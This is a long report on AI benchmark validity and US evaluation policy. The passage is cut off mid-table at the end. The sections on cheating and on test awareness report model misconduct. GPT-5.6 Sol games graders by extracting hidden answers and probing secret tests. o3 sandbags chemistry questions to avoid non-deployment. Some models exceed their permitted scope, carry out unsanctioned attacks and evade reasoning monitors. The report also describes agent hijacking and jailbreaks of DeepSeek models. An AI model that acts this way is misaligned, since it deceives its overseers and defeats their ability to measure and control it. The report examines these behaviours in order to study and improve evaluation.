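Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify using questionnaires to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A benchmark of "reasoning" or "harmlessness" needs the same kind of justification. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark designers provide one. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for work on language model benchmarks, which returned 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, from which 29 experts selected 445 for full review.

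Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 59 per cent of the papers had either a disputed definition or none. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4 per cent offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

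A benchmark can lose validity when it borrows questions from exams written for people. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model may do well on those questions and still fail on larger numbers, so its score does not show that it can do arithmetic in general.

When two of the review's experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also left out benchmarks that companies and evaluators publish without peer review, including many that influence decisions about frontier models.

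Psychologists also check a test by comparing its scores with those from other tests. The scores should agree with those from tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not simply follow those from tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues had already made a similar comparison for safety benchmarks. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it across many models.

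"Safetywashing" (2024) found that scores on some safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could train a larger model, get a higher truthfulness score and advertise this as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Scores on other tests, such as those for bias and for telling users what they want to hear, had a much weaker link with capability.

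A safety score that closely tracks capability can still be accurate, since a model that knows more may mislead people less often. But the score adds little to what a capability test already shows, and it does not measure the dangers that grow with capability, such as knowledge of how to make weapons, which tends to increase with the model's other knowledge.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

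Even a well-chosen task gives misleading results if the marking is wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests determine whether it has fixed the fault. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution and so rejected other correct ones.

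OpenAI had picked problems that its model often failed, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty, and a model that solved all the fair problems and no others would score about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Nobody knows how far this offsets the effect of the faulty problems.

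OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. It later examined a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that such flaws can distort safety cases as well as research priorities. Tests that reject correct answers are the greater worry when judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

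Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42 per cent. The corrected version followed in June, with 135 problems repaired and 12 removed. These changes affected 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, so a mathematician who solved every problem correctly could have scored only 62 per cent under the old answer key.

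Epoch AI had kept the problems unpublished so that they would not leak into training data. This probably also helped the errors go unnoticed, because few outsiders could check the answers. Designers who keep a benchmark's questions private therefore have to arrange checks of the answers themselves.

One way around the problem of leaked answers is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI has a newer benchmark of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, all unsolved when the benchmark was built. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Seventeen of the problems have since been solved, but no model tested by 29 October 2026 had a published knowledge cutoff later than the first of those solutions, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain a success. A failure is hard to interpret, because some of the problems may be too hard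 for anyone to solve.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model, which evaluators call a scaffold or harness, can matter more than the difference between two generations of models.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day.

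Its Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, about 19,000 dollars compared with 26,000.

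OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Changing two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

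ARC Prize uses a shared, minimal harness so that it can compare models from different companies consistently. It treats a model's performance with its developer's own features as a separate question, and now reports both results. Many news stories mixed the two, comparing the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored with its developer's features with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. Astra's comparable score, in the Standard harness, was 62.7 per cent.

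The higher score is the relevant one for a capability threshold, because a criminal would use whatever settings work best and customers get the developer's own harness anyway. Regulators should therefore ask for both the standardised result and the best result anyone has obtained.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

In place of a percentage, METR reports how long a task a model can handle. It hires software, machine-learning and security professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has a reliable time, METR estimates it. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. If a task takes people *t* hours, the predicted probability of success is

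*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at two hours and β at 1, the agent would succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish faster than people. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work in any job, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and the people whose times were used as the baseline were new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day.

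METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but none took people more than 30 hours. To locate a model's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR cannot observe where its success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

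An analysis by METR (2026) that March shows that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. When the analyst altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. When the analyst left out the tasks whose details are public, the estimate fell to just over 7 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and the change came mostly from a handful on which Opus 4.6 was especially strong.

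In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR's analysis suggested that correcting for random errors in the task times might lower the frontier models' horizons by about 30 per cent, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

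Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

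In June 2026 METR could not settle on any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR counts as cheating any exploit of a bug in the test environment or use of a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests used to grade it.

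The estimate by METR (2026) depended on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that is a year and a half of progress.

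Counting cheating attempts as failures, counting them as successes and discarding them all fail to recover the number METR wanted. Counting an attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts, but not uncertainty about which scoring rule to use.

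METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so a lower rate on a rewritten test may not mean that the model has become more honest. If a model breaks into the marking system, that is also useful evidence for anyone worried about cyberattacks.

### Tests that run out

Saturation, when the best models solve nearly everything in a test, used to take years. The UK's AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with no planted attack route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

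A saturated test can still be informative if evaluators record time and cost as well as success. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its predecessor needed more time and money. Defenders can use these figures to estimate how many criminals could afford such an attack.

METR added much longer tasks to its collection in November 2026. The title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week on the enlarged collection, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that a computer cannot score. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs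 useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's time horizons are badly misleading, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he compares them with OpenAI's records of its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50 per cent horizon for this work at a few hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

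The gap is real, but METR has long said that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. OpenAI's figures are also averages over very different jobs, with results ranging from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that runs finished models. These figures are rising quickly, with the 46 per cent up from 23 per cent in March. Someone deciding whether AI could soon automate AI research should give OpenAI's records more weight because they concern that research directly, even though OpenAI compiles them itself.

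### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to fix than a faulty answer key. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. A model may also recognise a test without writing it down, so the true rates are probably higher.

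*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) presents causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule, when they believe they are being evaluated.

Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors of its reasoning. thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, one should assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. The published evidence does not establish this, but it is a prudent assumption for anyone designing behavioural tests.

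Suppose an evaluator gives a model a chance to copy confidential files, and the model leaves them alone. If it recognised the test, the evaluator has learned little about how it behaves when it isn't being watched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond the task they have permission to do, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's perfect score did not carry over to AISI's simulations, where AISI found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The two tests differ in many ways, so evaluation awareness may not explain the different results.

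Recognising a test affects a failed attempt at a hard task much less. If a model cannot write a working exploit, knowing that it is being tested will not give it the skill. Its training has mostly rewarded it for solving such problems, so it usually has no reason to hold back. If it succeeds, it has the skill whether or not it recognised the test.

This difference blurs when a model has a reason to fail. In one of the joint experiments, OpenAI's o3 found out that a model that did too well on chemistry questions would not be deployed, and it deliberately gave some wrong answers, which evaluators call sandbagging. Every published capability threshold gives a model a similar reason to fail, since a high score may lead to restrictions and the model may have read the policy. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi mentions sandbagging as a possible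 explanation, though a small drop could also be chance.

Evaluators have some ways to check whether test results reflect a model's real abilities and behaviour. They can train a copy of the model on similar tasks with correct answers, because a model that already has the skill will usually perform well after little training. They can look for inconsistencies, such as a model failing easy questions but solving harder ones. With white-box access, they can also search the model's internal activations for signs of deception. These checks are better established for capability than for behaviour, because there is no answer key for how a model would act if it detected no sign of being observed.

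METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. On this view, an evaluation that finds no misbehaviour is good evidence only if the evaluators would have caught any that occurred. METR thinks outsiders need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check that.

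### Hidden questions and reporting standards

Several organisations have tried to fix the more ordinary faults. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define what they measure, keep some questions hidden, check for leaks, report error bars and analyse the models' mistakes. Most of this is standard practice in other sciences and requires few resources.

In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. A developer that follows it explains which threat a test concerns, how it elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on the same test, and which results would have changed its conclusion. The last item is the most useful, because a developer that has named such a result in advance cannot easily explain it away later. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on choosing an automated benchmark for a stated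 purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Both documents are voluntary, and good reporting does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

AILuminate, released in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, combines hidden questions with a grading rule that buyers can understand. It covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and breaches of privacy. The official test uses 12,000 prompts that developers do not see, and a group of specially trained models marks the answers. The grade depends on how often a system gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference built from small open-weight models. The last column assumes that the reference fails on 2 per cent of prompts:

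| Grade | Rule | Failure rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of answers unacceptable | below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | 0.1 to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1 to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3 to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | above 6% |

Unlike China's pass mark of 90 per cent, most of these grades are relative to a reference, so MLCommons can raise the standard by choosing a better one. A service graded "very good" with a failure rate of 0.9 per cent would still give 9,000 unacceptable answers to a million such requests. The test consists of single questions, mostly of the kind an ordinary user might ask, so it provides little information about persistent attackers or agents.

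### Thresholds that outlast their tests

A company or legislature that ties safeguards to a test should state in advance the point at which the test stops being informative, such as METR's limit of 16 hours. If a model's result falls beyond that point, or if the verdict depends on how the evaluators score cheating, the threshold could count as crossed until the developer produces better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this for biology in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could no longer rule out the danger.

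Without such a rule, the decision depends on judgement. METR did not trust any of its horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably right, but an argument from the trend would fail for a model that jumped ahead of it, which is the kind of model a threshold is meant to identify.

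If a developer treats the threshold as crossed whenever a test saturates, each new model would eventually face the strictest safeguards whatever its actual risk, because every test saturates eventually. The developer needs another way to show that a model is below the threshold, such as a harder test, a laboratory trial or records of what its agents achieve in real work. Outsiders must be able to examine that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

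Making a behavioural test harder may not help, because the model may recognise the new version as a test too. The rule would then have to require precautions that work even if the model misbehaves, such as disconnecting its test computers from the internet and giving people the power to stop it.

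## 2024 to 2026: classified federal tests and state audit laws in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to classify a benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, which can keep the test out of developers' training data. The federal scheme is voluntary. California and New York have meanwhile passed laws that require developers to publish how they assess their models for catastrophic risks. Neither the federal scheme nor the state laws make a model's release depend on a test result.

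### A new name and a new assignment

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST and continued to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

The institute's assignment changed more than its methods. Under President Biden, its first tasks had included developing standards for safe AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center must also assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that adversaries' systems may carry. CAISI's report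 on DeepSeek covered security flaws, which matter to anyone who uses a model, along with adoption and competition, which are matters of trade policy.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published the report on 30 September 2025. It had tested seven models on 19 benchmarks. Three were from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1), and four were American (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

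The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 at 35 per cent lower cost on average, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.

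The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

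Lutnick presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This exposed CAISI to the charge that it had mixed safety with trade rivalry, and parts of the report support it. The report compared running costs, although a higher cost does not make a model more dangerous, and noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, which is not a defect. It also used the strongest American model to compare ability and a cheaper one to compare cost, so a buyer would not necessarily get both advantages from the same product. The department that published the report also promotes American exports.

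The security findings are more credible because the DeepSeek models are open-weight and anyone can repeat the tests. CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the results don't reflect any extra filters in that service. The jailbreak figure matters less than it might seem, because a criminal who downloads an open model can remove its refusals altogether. Hijacking is a more serious problem because its victims are ordinary users.

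CAISI's later reports included findings favorable to Chinese models, which makes it hard to dismiss the center as an advertiser of American products. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, but NIST reported that V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026 CAISI judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The UK's AISI had found a similar gap.

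For these comparisons, CAISI places models on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91 per cent of them. The scale lets CAISI combine benchmarks of different difficulty, though a model's position still depends on which benchmarks are included.

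CAISI continued the political test in its December 2025 report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. According to NIST, CAISI calculated the average percentage of party talking points that a model agreed with. This score does not help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it covers defending government and private computers. Section 3 covers model testing and gave three bodies 60 days to carry it out: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security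 Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

The agencies had to produce a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". NIST, CAISI's parent, only advises.

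They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-protected networks. The NSA runs its benchmark and tells the company that the model is covered. Government testers use the model for 30 days before it goes to partners that the company and the government choose together. These partners, say twenty banks and electricity suppliers, use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals find them. The public release comes later still. But the company could have declined at any point. If the testers discovered in the third week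 that the model could shut down a power grid, Section 3 would give them no way to delay its release.

Thirty days is long for outside testing, as AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: its developer may not take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. The order also provides no new money, and a federal store of sensitive details about frontier models would be an attractive target for spies.

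The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the criteria would not apply to a model that was bad at hacking but could guide a novice through growing a virus.

Section 3 ends with a rule that it may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 to make the voluntary review a condition of release. But the rule does not bind Congress or affect the government's powers under other laws. Within about a week of signing the order, the administration banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

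A developer that declines the review therefore cannot assume that the government will not intervene against its model. This gives developers a reason to take part, but they can plan for a written rule much more easily than for a sudden ban.

### A finished framework and an end to public reports

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Although the order itself was public, the White House had still not published the framework for carrying it out by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

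In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. An assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared on 17 July despite the pause, but it concerned a Chinese model and did not help the public judge Mythos or Astra. Members of Congress were asking in August why the reports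 had stopped, and in November the center was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### The case for secrecy, and one agency as author and judge

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions secret. Published tests tend to end up in developers' training data, and a realistic hacking test may use unpatched software flaws, so publishing it would help attackers. If the threshold were public, developers could aim to stay just below it. A model with access to the NSA's criteria might also fail on purpose, as OpenAI's o3 did on some chemistry questions.

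These arguments apply to the questions and perhaps to the threshold, but much less to the verdicts. The NSA could announce that a model is covered without revealing how it knows. This might help thieves choose which model to steal, but the companies that sell dangerous models have so far been less secretive about them than the government has. OpenAI itself announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical level.

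Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI kept its FrontierMath problems private and later found errors in 42 per cent of them. Even fewer people can read a classified benchmark, and the NSA's is particularly vulnerable to undetected errors. Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch an error.

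Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use. This would take some time but would preserve the secrecy.

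The proposal works well against technical errors but less well against political pressure, because the defence department sponsors the centers Liu has in mind and also includes the NSA. An assessor that depends on the agency whose work it checks has a conflict of interest similar to that of an assessor funded by a developer.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. If a bank gets a powerful model a month before its rivals, it can repair its systems first. Without published criteria, a company the government excludes cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right connections.

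### A small center moves closer to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in sixteen months.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In April its new director lost the job within days of getting it. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean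 Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the center to stop publishing.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former officials who did not want to be named. Critics fear the center might soften or bury findings that embarrass the government or the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

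Both could happen. AISI is also part of a ministry, and its influence on the British government is one of its strengths, but it still publishes results that outsiders can check against those of other testers. When a center reports only to the White House and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its findings have been changed.

### DualChem

One recent product of the center's work, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, is public, at least in summary. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement from February 2025, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, written by experts and reviewed by people with doctorates. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses ambiguous questions whose answers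 could help somebody make either a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark. On average, they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. With 600 questions, that score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish the best models from the average but not from close rivals.

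More worryingly, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although Scale had expected them to. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. To correct this, a developer would have to make the model better at assessing risk. Making it refuse more questions of every kind would turn away the students and chemists who ask most of them.

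Scale's research lead says the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from a model. The published scores do not measure uplift, because no group of novices did the same work without a model. A high DualChem score is a reason to run a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues, but it does not replace one.

Scale has kept the questions hidden so that models cannot learn them. It also sells to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in it in 2025, so the government has reason to check the answer key itself. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a separate programme with unpublished test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

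A bank of questions does little to test agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

### The White House Accord

Trump met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on the day he changed the government's word for AI. They signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the accord promises "four layers of controls and audits", which include each company's own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by its board. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

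The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The auditors' standard is weak because the designer decides what the system is for. An auditor could confirm that a model built to find software flaws finds them as intended, but the public would still not know whether the company should sell it. The press accounts of the page mention no deadline, no duty to publish the audits and no consequence for a bad audit.

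Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. Congress did not pass it, and it creates no penalty. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that broke a public promise, but the Accord is so loosely worded that the FTC would struggle to prove a breach.

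### California and New York write duties into law

California's legislature had already passed a much stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required them to be able to shut down any covered model completely. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

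Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection to judging models by size applies to this law too, so its lighter duties probably mattered more to his decision. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but does not forbid any release. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes the role of outside evaluators.

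The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, in force from January 2027) |
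|---|---|---|---|
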